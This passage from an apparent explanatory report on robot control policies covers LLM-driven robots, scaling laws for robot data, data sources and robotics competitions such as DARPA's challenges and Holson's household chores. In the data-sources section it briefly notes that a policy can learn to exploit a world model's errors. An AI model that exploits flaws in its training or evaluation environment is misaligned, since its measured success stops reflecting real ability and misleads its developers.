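The separate effects also can't simply be multiplied. Extra steps help a model only if it can notice a mistake and try something else. Neither team gave GPT-5.5 the extra steps or the demonstrations, and a weak model might gain nothing from them.

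In the July study, Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. This suggests that the newer models had become better at getting spatial details from the images that the descriptions left out. Astra's makers had also improved its ability to use a computer, which involves finding the right point in a screenshot. The same skill might help a model choose where a gripper should go, but these tests do not measure whether it does.

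With the same model and step limit, Astra's results range from 9.7% to 54.2% depending on the interface. Both teams let Astra set gripper positions in their starting setups, but one measured 22.5% and the other 15.6%, which suggests that the wording of the instructions and other details changed the result by several percentage points.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found a similar effect on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra chose its movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of picking out the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose among ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials, even though the test was easier.

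The interface also includes feedback. In the RoboColiseum tests, the control software normally reported to Astra how far each movement had missed its target. Without this information, Astra's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average trial grew from 33 to 58 minutes, according to 华尔街见闻.

**Unlimited time.** Raising the step limit tenfold shows the value of more attempts, but under both limits the simulator waited while Astra worked out each move. To test the effect of thinking time, researchers could run the same trials twice, once with the simulator paused while Astra thinks and once with it running. SenseTime's researchers built a simulated apartment in which time does not stop, but they describe only a few trials and give no success rate. In one, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner when an egg had set, but about 90 seconds passed before the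 burner was off, and by then the egg was charred. In another, Astra left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table.

None of these tests can show whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes that Astra could normally solve and made changes that would upset a memorised routine. Astra still succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and in four when they reversed the directions of the coordinates. In one of the successful trials, the model wrote that it had been judging forward and back the wrong way round. This suggests some ability to correct itself during a trial, but a model trained on many kinds of robot could have that ability too. SenseTime's tests on eight robots also leave open whether Astra was trained on robot data.

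Playground's comparison of robot ratings with coding ability did not identify the cause either. The clearest experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, but only a company that trains such models could do this. Outsiders can at least test old and new models on the same hardware. Artificial Analysis has the equipment to do so. In October it previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, a benchmark that uses real robot arms in its own laboratory.

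### Speed and cost

Astra is very slow. At RoboDojo's standard limits, a trial contains between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but SenseTime's trials took an average of 55 minutes of computation, at least 40 times as long as the movement. With the tenfold limit, the average trial took more than three hours. Even on a LIBERO variant that Astra had almost mastered, each trial lasted nearly an hour. The Unitree G1 spent about 90% of each real run waiting for the next decision.

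Walking shows the problem most clearly. Huxiu reports that when someone let Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it kept going for about five seconds. The Galbot Team paused the simulator instead, and thirty seconds of humanoid movement then took 250 calls at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. For the real G1, SenseTime's researchers left the walking to the manufacturer's controller and had Astra choose only the direction and speed. The robot reached its goal in all three trials.

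The price varies widely with the task. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Robocurve's runs cost $0.94 each with Astra and $2.12 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Toropov paid about $5 per trial. SenseTime's researchers estimate that a million tokens (the small pieces of text and images that a model processes) cost about a dollar in this kind of work, because most of them repeat earlier input, which the provider charges less for.

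At that rate, each of the Galbot Team's RoboDojo trials would cost about $23 with Astra alone and $12 with Astra and π0.5 together. Including the cost of failed trials, each completed task would cost about $87 with Astra alone and $26 with the pair. Adding π0.5, the trained policy, cuts the cost per success by more than two-thirds, partly because the pair fails less often.

A pairing doesn't always use fewer tokens than direct control, though. In SenseTime's tests, reviewing every one of π0.5's movements took three times as many. Reviewing four movements at a time took nearly as few tokens as direct control and didn't reduce success.

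Giving the model better information also saves time. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a small robot had to press a lift button. In simulation, giving Astra the robot's exact shape and camera positions cut the average time by 57%, and giving it records of earlier successful attempts cut it by 69%. On the real robot, the same kind of help from the simulator roughly halved the time, although this result comes from only 12 trials.

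Some researchers told Williams that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Others doubt it. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on the robot, so a robot would probably need a smaller policy on board in case its internet connection failed.

For repeated jobs, the model can develop a control program before the robot starts. The ACE-CaP Team had Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs for eight tasks, then ran each task 30 times on a real two-armed robot without using the model during the trials. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*. The user pays for each program only once, but each new chore needs a new program.

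## Scaling studies and what makes a policy scalable

A control program written for one chore does nothing for the next. Many robot developers hope instead for a *scalable* policy, whose range and reliability keep improving with more data, computation or use, without new engineering for each task. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether a policy is scalable, but researchers and companies use at least five criteria:

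- *Predictable gains.* Error falls along a known curve as data, computation or model size grows. This is the main claim of Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by a company that trains models for many kinds of robot.
- *One set of weights.* The same trained network serves many tasks, places and bodies. (Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) Physical Intelligence has pursued this since π0.
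- *Less human work per added task.* Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that robots should not need huge amounts of data for every new task.
- *Improvement from experience.* The policy learns from its own attempts. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly leave out a working robot that turns experience into lasting skills and then faces a different task.
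- *Speed and cost.* The policy runs fast and cheaply enough for paid work. Generalist counts speed as part of "mastery", along with reliability and the ability to improvise.

### What a power law costs

The usual formula for predictable gains is a power law:

error = a × N^(−b)

If a policy's error follows the power law error = aN^(−b), N is the amount of data, a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, or about ten times as much when b = 0.3. Cutting a 40% failure rate to 5% takes three halvings, so it needs about 1,000 times as much data. With b = 0.6, the same improvement needs only 32 times as much.

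Benjie Holson told Scientific American that each step toward generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. This would match b = 0.3 if each step halved the failures. But Holson was speaking loosely about changes such as a different table, lighting or sock, and had not fitted a curve.

The exponent also depends on which quantity N represents. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared adding demonstrations with adding places and objects. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which need no robot, and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real arm. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle (with the cap on) and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

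For each task, the researchers collected data in 32 settings, each a different place with its own object, and trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of them. They tested the policies in eight new places with new objects, shuffling the order of the policies and using the same starting positions for each. On the mouse task, the progress score rose from 0.13 out of 1 with one training setting to 0.92 with 32. A power law fitted to the gap between each score and a perfect one has an exponent of about −0.68 for the mouse task and −0.58 for pouring, so halving the gap takes about three times as many settings.

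Extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. In a test with 16 places and 64 objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 400 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. Spreading the same number of demonstrations across more settings helped a great deal. On the mouse task, about 900 demonstrations gave a score of 0.56 when they came from eight settings and 0.87 when they came from 32.

The fitted curve predicts that a mouse score of 0.99 would take 1,191 settings, which the researchers did not test. This extrapolation is risky because a power law with this exponent cuts the gap by 38% at every doubling, but the measured gap shrank by 2% from one setting to two and by 62% from 16 to 32.

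The recipe also worked on two other tasks. Trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 settings, policies tested in new places folded a towel in 87.5% of trials and unplugged a charger in 90%. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. Both tasks were simple, and each had its own policy.

Precise tasks need much more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks. The failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations. But for any fixed success rate, the logarithm of the data needed rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a limit specific to the task. If reducing P − c from 4 millimetres to 2 multiplies the data needed by ten, reducing it from 2 to 1 multiplies it by a further hundred, because 1/(P − c) rises by twice as much.

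### Prediction error and real success

Many scaling curves for robots plot *prediction error* rather than success. Researchers hold back some recordings, have the network predict the human's next movements, and average the squared differences between the predicted and recorded movements. Prediction error is easy to measure because no robot has to move, but it can be misleading.

Suppose a cup stands in the way, and people pass it 5 centimetres to the left half the time and 5 centimetres to the right the other half. A policy that always goes straight ahead knocks over the cup, and its mean squared error is 25 because it is 5 centimetres off every time. A policy that picks a side at random avoids the cup but scores worse, with an error of 50, because it is exactly right half the time and 10 centimetres off otherwise.

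Recordings also cover only the situations people got into. On a real robot, a small error can put the robot in a position nobody recorded, where the next prediction may be worse.

In the 2024 pouring experiments, prediction error correlated almost perfectly with real scores when both places and objects varied (−0.98), but less strongly when only the objects varied (−0.73). One way of training the network with fewer resources gave a lower prediction error than full training (0.0049 against 0.0060) but a worse score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

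Generalist measured how both prediction error and success on real robots changed with scale for GEN-0. It pretrained models of different sizes on up to 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving with more data. For large enough models, prediction error after further training on a task followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised success rates. The best results, with success rates of up to 99%, also needed more than 550 hours of data on the tasks themselves. Generalist fitted the power law to prediction error, however, so it does not forecast how often a robot will succeed.

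*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) links the two measures more clearly. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of hand-held-gripper data and then gave all of them the same second stage of training, mostly on robot data. It tested them on four jobs, such as storing shoes and packing a bag, in places and with objects that were absent from training. Prediction error fell with more data, and success rose:

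| Hours of hand-held-gripper data | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The failure rate fell from 47% at 2,500 hours to 25% at 20,000 hours, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.3. If that trend held, a failure rate of about 12% would take 200,000 hours, and 1% would take nearly a billion. Xiaomi's final model used over 100,000 hours, so 200,000 is within reach, but a billion isn't. A laundry or a factory would probably need other methods to reach a 1% failure rate.

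Larger models helped too, though less. Success rose from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found the same general trend on 25 tasks. Success and progress scores rose as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the pattern was similar on three different robots.

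More data doesn't always help. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a policy to fold clothes on a two-armed robot. Success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have reached about 88%. The small drop could easily be chance, but Xu and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the levelling-off. They argue that the remaining failures start in situations that only the policy's own mistakes create, which expert demonstrations don't include.

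### One network for many tasks, places and bodies

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in unfamiliar homes and Xiaomi ran tests in new surroundings, but both used familiar kinds of job. The tests show that a policy can use a skill in a new place, but not that it can do a new kind of job there.

**Tasks.** New combinations of skills are much harder. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, tests this separately:

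| RoboCasa365 tasks | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills, seen in training | 39.6% | 80.2% |
| Multi-step tasks, seen in training | 7.1% | 57.1% |
| Multi-step tasks, not seen in training | 1.2% | 32.1% |

Some progress on many tasks comes from better data. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a policy for 100 simulated chores. On ten tasks that its developers reviewed in two successive years, the rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. The earlier policy often stopped too soon. The developers traced many of these errors to the ends of the demonstrations, where the operator had kept moving after finishing the job, so they cut those frames. The robot also fell less often and no longer got stuck, but failures of dexterity were about as common as before.

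Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs. It then controlled real robots without further training, even when the researchers restricted some joints. This is strong evidence that training on many bodies works for legged robots, but we can infer little from it about hands, where a change of finger shape can alter how the robot must hold every object.

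Many impressive results do not strictly meet this criterion. When a company trains a general model further for each job, it ends up with one set of weights per job. A robot that switches between jobs then needs a way to choose the right set, and improving one set does not automatically improve the others.

### How much teaching a new task needs

Specialised copies would matter less if they were very cheap to make. Developers have reported large reductions in the human data that a new task requires:

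| System | Human data per new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Model based on π0.6, December 2025 | under 9 hours for most tasks | 52% |
| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | about 1 hour on the robot | 99% on three tasks |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | about 9 hours | 75% on four tasks |
| Generalist's GEN-1.5, August 2026 | 5 minutes | 83% on ten short tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | one example of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% on ten short tasks |

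The tasks differ too much in difficulty for the rows to form a single trend. The first row comes from Holson's household challenges, which include using a key and spreading peanut butter, while GEN-1.5's tasks were short and simple.

Comparisons on the same tasks are more informative. Physical Intelligence repeated its tests with a vision-language model that had no earlier robot training. After the same task-specific training, this model completed none of the tasks and had an average progress score of 9%, compared with 72% for the robot model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a similar comparison with π0.5, which succeeded in 40% of trials on the four new tasks after training on the same data. Earlier robot training reduces the training a new task needs, and better earlier training seems to reduce it further.

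Generalist compared its own models on three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. A model with no earlier training averaged 19%, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. GEN-1 was trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings, but Generalist had also changed the training methods, let the model learn from experience and altered how it runs on the robot, so the rise from 64% to 99% can't be credited to data alone. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried.

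*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a new ability in Generalist's model, which keeps the last 30 seconds of video and movement in memory. If a person inserts a short recording of a task into that memory, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar, the robot can attempt the task immediately, with no change to the model's weights. Generalist had not trained the model to do this. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised success from 59% to 83% and changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so Generalist compared the training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

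How general this ability is depends on what the model already knew. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* notes that all the main figures come from Generalist, which has not released enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. It also quotes Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, cautioning that success from one example depends on how close the new task is to the training data. Generalist says it did not deliberately include the test tasks in the training data. But a collection of millions of everyday activities probably contains many zips and jars, so a fairer test would let outsiders choose the tasks.

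### Learning from experience

A robot's failures show where its training falls short. The simplest way to use them is to have a person take over when the robot gets into trouble, record the correction and add it to the training data. Xu and colleagues did this with a version of their clothes-folding policy that succeeded 58% of the time. Over three rounds, they collected more corrections for the parts of the job the policy did worst, and its success rate rose to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

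This gain came after extra expert demonstrations had stopped helping, although the two experiments started from different versions of the policy. People corrected the robot in the same environment where the researchers tested it. The 93% shows that a robot can become reliable in the place where it is used, but some of the gain might disappear in another laundry.

Physical Intelligence goes further in *π∗0.6* (2025), which also uses attempts that no human corrected. Its method, called RECAP, works in rounds:

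1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person sometimes steps in.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from each situation how well the attempt will turn out.
3. The method compares each movement's outcome with that prediction. A movement that did better than expected has a positive *advantage*.
4. The policy trains on good and bad movements together, with the advantage as an extra input. At work, it receives the input that stands for a good movement.

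The bad attempts are useful because the policy learns to tell them from good ones instead of copying them. *Physical AI* points out that working in rounds also lets developers test each new version on the robot before using it.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes, assembling boxes and making espresso. If failures fell at the rate shown by Xiaomi's curve, halving them with demonstrations alone would take ten times as much data.

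These gains were on specific tasks, after training on data from those tasks. *Teach and Grow* describes the harder version of the criterion, that practice at one task should leave the robot better prepared for the next. Someone could test this by teaching a robot 20 tasks in random order and recording how much human time each one takes to reach, say, 90% success. If the later tasks take less time on average, practice on earlier tasks is helping.

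### Speed and cost

Scaling can make the last criterion harder to meet, because larger models need more computation for every movement. Enlarging Xiaomi's model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters raised its success rate by four percentage points, which may not be worth a slower robot or a more expensive computer.

Specialised policies are still small enough to be fast. Xu and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter policy runs on a single consumer graphics card and plans new movements ten times a second, whereas GPT-6 Astra often takes tens of seconds to make one decision. Training can also help a policy finish tasks faster without making it larger. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, while π0 and GEN-0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Generalist attributes this partly to learning from experience and partly to its recordings of people, who work faster with their own hands than when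 steering a robot.

### Where the data will come from

Companies disagree about which kind of data can grow large enough. The main candidates are data from robots, recordings from hand-held or wearable devices, ordinary human video, simulation, and the text and images used to train general language models.

**Robot data** fits the robot exactly, including its cameras, joints and mistakes. The best argument for it is that working robots could produce it as a by-product, so every robot sold would add to the training data. Until many robots are at work, though, each hour of data requires a robot and an operator. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, describes such data as expensive and tied to particular hardware and surroundings.

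**Hand-held and wearable devices** record movements precisely without a robot. In November 2025, Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week this way. The company trains its own models from scratch and calls the usual practice of building on vision and language models a "crutch". Data from these devices currently has the strongest evidence behind it, since both GEN-1 and Xiaomi's results depend on it. Collecting the data still takes a lot of labour. An engineer quoted by 华尔街见闻 estimates that another company would need about 1,000 people for most of a year to collect 270,000 hours.

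**Human video** could be more plentiful still, because it needs only a camera. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. But video doesn't record forces or exact movements, so software has to infer them. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that success on simulated tasks rose from 69.5% with no human video to 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000 hours. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added an average of about 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about two million hours. The gains were larger in unfamiliar conditions.

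The way the software labels the video may matter more than the number of hours. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added human video with different labels. One version used estimates of hand motion. Another used a network that learns its own codes for the changes between video frames. Each figure is the average of 60 trials on real robots:

| Labels | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
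|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Learned codes | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

With hand-motion labels, adding the last 2,000 hours of data erased the whole gain. On a task with a cup, success fell from 20 of 20 trials to 8 of 20. One unlucky training run could explain the drop, but the result shows that a company can't assume a million hours of data will be better than a hundred thousand.

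**Simulation** costs the least per extra hour of data. Fu describes a method that starts with a scan of the objects and a video of a person doing the task, which takes about ten minutes. Software then generates pictures of a robot doing the same task from many starting positions. One graphics processor produces these demonstrations 27 times as fast as a human teleoperator. NVIDIA used 50 generated demonstrations for each of eight new actions, and its robot's success rate ranged from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button, and averaged 47%. However, generated data can misrepresent contact. *Physical AI* warns that a policy can learn to exploit a world model's errors, so developers still have to measure results on real robots.

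**General language models** are the newest candidate. The best argument for them is that their makers already pay for huge amounts of data and computation, and the newest models control robots much better than earlier ones did. If this continues, robotics would benefit from scaling that other customers pay for. Physical Intelligence argued in December 2025 that text alone cannot teach physical skill, because nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. Astra's later results partly support both sides. It did better than trained policies on RoboDojo's unfamiliar tasks but worse on precise ones. OpenAI may also have trained it on robot data.

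The sources may also work better together than alone. On RoboDojo, for example, Astra more than tripled its success rate when it studied robot demonstrations and reviewed π0.5's movements. To find the best mixture, researchers would have to spend the same budget on each source and compare the resulting policies on the same robots. Studies so far mostly vary the amount of one source, which shows whether it helps but not whether spending the money on another source would have helped more.

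## Competitions and challenge tasks as milestones

A challenge task directly tests whether any robot can yet do a specific job, such as washing a greasy pan, which is hard to learn from a scaling curve. An organiser sets the task and the rules in advance, then records whether anyone completes it. Developers can't choose a task that suits their robot, and because the goal is public, they can't easily redefine it afterwards.

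The main weakness is that a single success may be enough. If a robot succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success within 29 attempts. At a minute per attempt, its developers could film a convincing video in half an hour. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs five attempts for the same chance, but the two videos would look the same. Contests held on a fixed day limit retries, so teams have less opportunity to show only their successes.

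### Three contests and the wait for practical use

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert route in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried, and the best covered about 7 miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran the Grand Challenge again in October 2005 (DARPA, 2006). The agency closed the area to the teams more than two months ahead and revealed the exact 132-mile route two hours before the start. Staff followed each vehicle and could stop it, but nobody could steer it. Five of the 23 finalists completed the route, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

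The best result rose from 5% of the route to all of it in 19 months, but the median finalist covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the route. The course had no ordinary traffic, and DARPA acknowledged that driving safely in all environments remained a challenge. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the armed forces fell far short of that.

Civilian use took longer still. The roboticist Benjie Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the wait after Stanley's win was 15 years there and 19 years for Holson. Ridership then grew quickly, reaching 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

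The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition prompted by the Fukushima nuclear accident, held its finals in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Each task earned one point, and time broke ties. The robots had no safety tether. People guided them remotely over a radio link that DARPA deliberately interrupted once the robot was indoors, so the robot had to manage some steps alone.

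Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the other robots fell over. Eleven years later, disaster crews still don't routinely use humanoids. The early paid work for humanoids was much simpler. In 2024, one was moving plastic crates around a US warehouse.

**Warehouse picking.** In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, also in 2015, a robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed products from a shelf without human help. A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with 148 points. Its robot used a vacuum-cleaner nozzle with a suction cup, which could lift almost every product without a carefully planned grasp. MIT came second with 88 points and credited its perception and planning software rather than its gripper, according to Robohub.

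A year later, the winning robot picked about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, and failed in about one attempt in six. Commercial robots were picking loose goods from open bins by 2019. Reaching into packed shelves took longer, and Amazon presented Vulcan, its robot for that job, only in 2025.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the waits seem to depend on how much harm a failure can do and how closely the contest resembled the job. Dropping an item in a warehouse does little harm, and the contest shelf resembled a real one, whereas a driverless car can kill someone, and an empty desert track is very different from a city street.

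### Holson's fifteen tasks

Household chores fall in between. A robot that fails to fold a shirt does little harm, but homes vary far more than warehouse shelves. In September 2025, Holson published a set of chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* after a robot sports event in Beijing disappointed him. The table shows who had completed each chore when he announced a second round (PI stands for Physical Intelligence).

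| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC | Self-closing push door with a lever: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door with a lever: PI |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI |
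| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange without tools: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: PI | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

Holson performed the tasks himself in a silver bodysuit and allowed robots ten times as long as he took. Entries had to be uncut, normal-speed videos of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The first robot to succeed won the medal, and later entrants could claim one by being at least 25% faster. Holson was the only judge and reserved the right to be arbitrary.

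Whether a competition requires autonomy matters because a medal won under human control doesn't measure a policy's performance. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, a robot hand won events such as opening bottles and connecting cables while a person controlled it in real time, according to MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*.

Holson also used the tasks to forecast progress. He thought robots trained on human demonstrations had poor control of force, little use of individual fingers, no sense of touch and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres, so he picked chores that seemed to need more. He expected robots to complete the bronze tasks within a month or two, most silver and gold ones within the next six months, and the hardest after a year or more. He guessed that the dress shirt, which involves small buttons and a narrow sleeve, would take three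 to ten years.

The first medal went to IHMC, a Florida research institute that placed second in DARPA's 2015 finals. In October 2025, its robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds.

### Physical Intelligence's answer

On December 22, 2025, Physical Intelligence published videos of eleven of the tasks. It had fine-tuned its latest general model, based on π0.6, on demonstrations of the chores. It used under nine hours of data for most tasks and about eight for turning the sock.

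The company counted ten of the eleven as within the rules. The exception was the orange, for which the robot used a metal tool because its gripper couldn't peel one. The key was borderline because Holson's rules had a person drop the keys into the robot's hand, but this robot picked its key up from a table. Holson counted the task as done but still offers a medal for a stricter version, in which the robot uses only the hand that receives the key.

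The robots used simpler hardware than Holson had thought possible. They had two-finger grippers and cameras but no force sensors, he explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A wrist camera can substitute for force sensors because it shows the rubber fingertips bending or the knife pressing into the bread. Holson had designed the challenge for mobile robots, but the company used arms on a fixed base for some tasks and expected that a mobile base would not have made them harder. The dress shirt task was impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which training could not fix.

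Holson judged the videos, but the company ran the trials and counted its own successes. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) reports that, according to the company, every video shows autonomous work. The average success rate was 52%, and the company admits that the policies are often inconsistent. It had not used its methods for learning from the robot's own attempts, so it could probably have done better than 52%.

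In April 2026 the Chinese company Star Motion Era announced faster times on three tasks, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that the robot used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence, and peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 with the tool. If the orange video meets Holson's rules, it fills one of the three remaining gaps in the table. Neither report gives a success rate, so these times show only how fast the robot was on a good attempt.

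Holson told Scientific American in 2026 that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. Although he has just watched robots do most of his hardest chores, he still expects a long wait because reliability and safety remain unsolved. A robot that succeeds at a chore might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

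A robot's safety depends partly on its body. A humanoid that starts to fall has to swing a leg forward very fast, which could hurt someone nearby, and one that loses power falls down. Holson therefore prefers arms on a wheeled base for early home robots.

Holson's second round, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, adds fifteen harder tasks. Some need speed, such as catching an egg or hammering in a nail. Others are long, such as putting on a duvet cover, for which a robot has 46 minutes. Readers had complained that a robot could pass a cleaning task in the original challenge by waving a sponge around, so the new version starts with a large ketchup spill and requires a counter with no residue. He also dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, because companies kept speeding them up. The new videos will be harder to time unless a clock is visible or the company states the playback speed.

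### Four meanings of "solved"

Robots had beaten Holson's test in one sense, as reported in headlines. But "solved" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Holson's original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Done once | One complete, autonomous attempt | 12 of 15 when the second round began |
| Done repeatedly in one place | A success rate over many counted trials | 52% on average for Physical Intelligence |
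| Done in new places | Trials with rooms and objects absent from training | Holson expects many failures |
| Done at a useful speed and cost | Time, human help and money per finished job | The rules allow ten times human time |

Robots can satisfy these claims in different orders. Stanley completed a route it had never driven, which is evidence of generalisation, but it did so only once. A towel-folding robot in a laundry may be reliable and cheap enough to justify its cost and still fail in another building. Anyone told that a task is solved therefore has to ask which claim the evidence supports.

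Failures also make a robot slower overall. Suppose a robot uses all the time that Holson allows, which is 10 times what a human takes, and succeeds in 52% of its attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it needs about 10/0.52, or 19, times as long as a human for each finished job. Someone also has to notice the failures and reset the scene, which includes cleaning the kitchen after a failed attempt at a peanut butter sandwich.

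Sports records can also make robots seem more generally capable than they are. In April 2026, a humanoid ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes that it had a map of the course in advance and a crew of handlers. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told the magazine that seeing a robot do one thing well fools people into assuming that it has a human's general competence. A person who can run that fast can almost certainly fold a shirt, but the same inference fails for robots.

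### Building a challenge that records degrees

Organisers can keep the public goal and still learn much more than whether anyone reached it, most simply by requiring repeated trials. In the qualifying round for the 2005 Grand Challenge, 43 teams ran a 2.5-mile course, with at least three attempts each. Twenty-three teams completed the course at least once, but only five completed all three runs.

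Testing at unseen sites shows whether a robot can do the job elsewhere. DARPA kept its desert route secret, and Amazon, in its last contest in 2017, showed teams half of the products less than an hour before each run. For the sock task, an organiser could borrow ten homes that no entrant had visited and give each robot ten attempts in each, with different socks. This would give a better estimate of how the robot would perform in another home than a hundred attempts in one home.

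Organizers should also record how long each attempt takes, including any resets and human help. With only a 100-second limit, a robot that takes 11 seconds scores the same as one that takes 99. Recorded times would show whether later entrants are getting closer to human speed.

Failures are the hardest results to obtain, because companies have little reason to publish them. A competition organiser can require entrants to register each attempt before it starts, as ManipulationNet does, and can release every video. DARPA published the distance covered by each of its 23 finalists, including one that covered only a mile. Records of failures help readers distinguish a robot that drops the sock in every home from one that fails only in dim light, which is a different problem. Readers could not make that distinction from a list of winners.

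DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event, excluding the prize, and used more than 200 staff in the final two weeks. It limited the number of expensive trials by screening teams in stages, from 136 videos to 118 site visits, 43 places in the qualifying round and 23 in the desert. The video scores correlated significantly with how far the vehicles later drove. Holson's uncut videos could similarly be a cheap way to choose which household robots to test in strangers' homes.

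## Operating records from robots at work

A contest shows what a robot did on one day. An employer needs to know how much it finishes in a month of shifts, how often someone has to step in and what each finished job costs. Five measures cover most of this:

- *Units per hour* is the number of jobs the robot finishes correctly in an hour.
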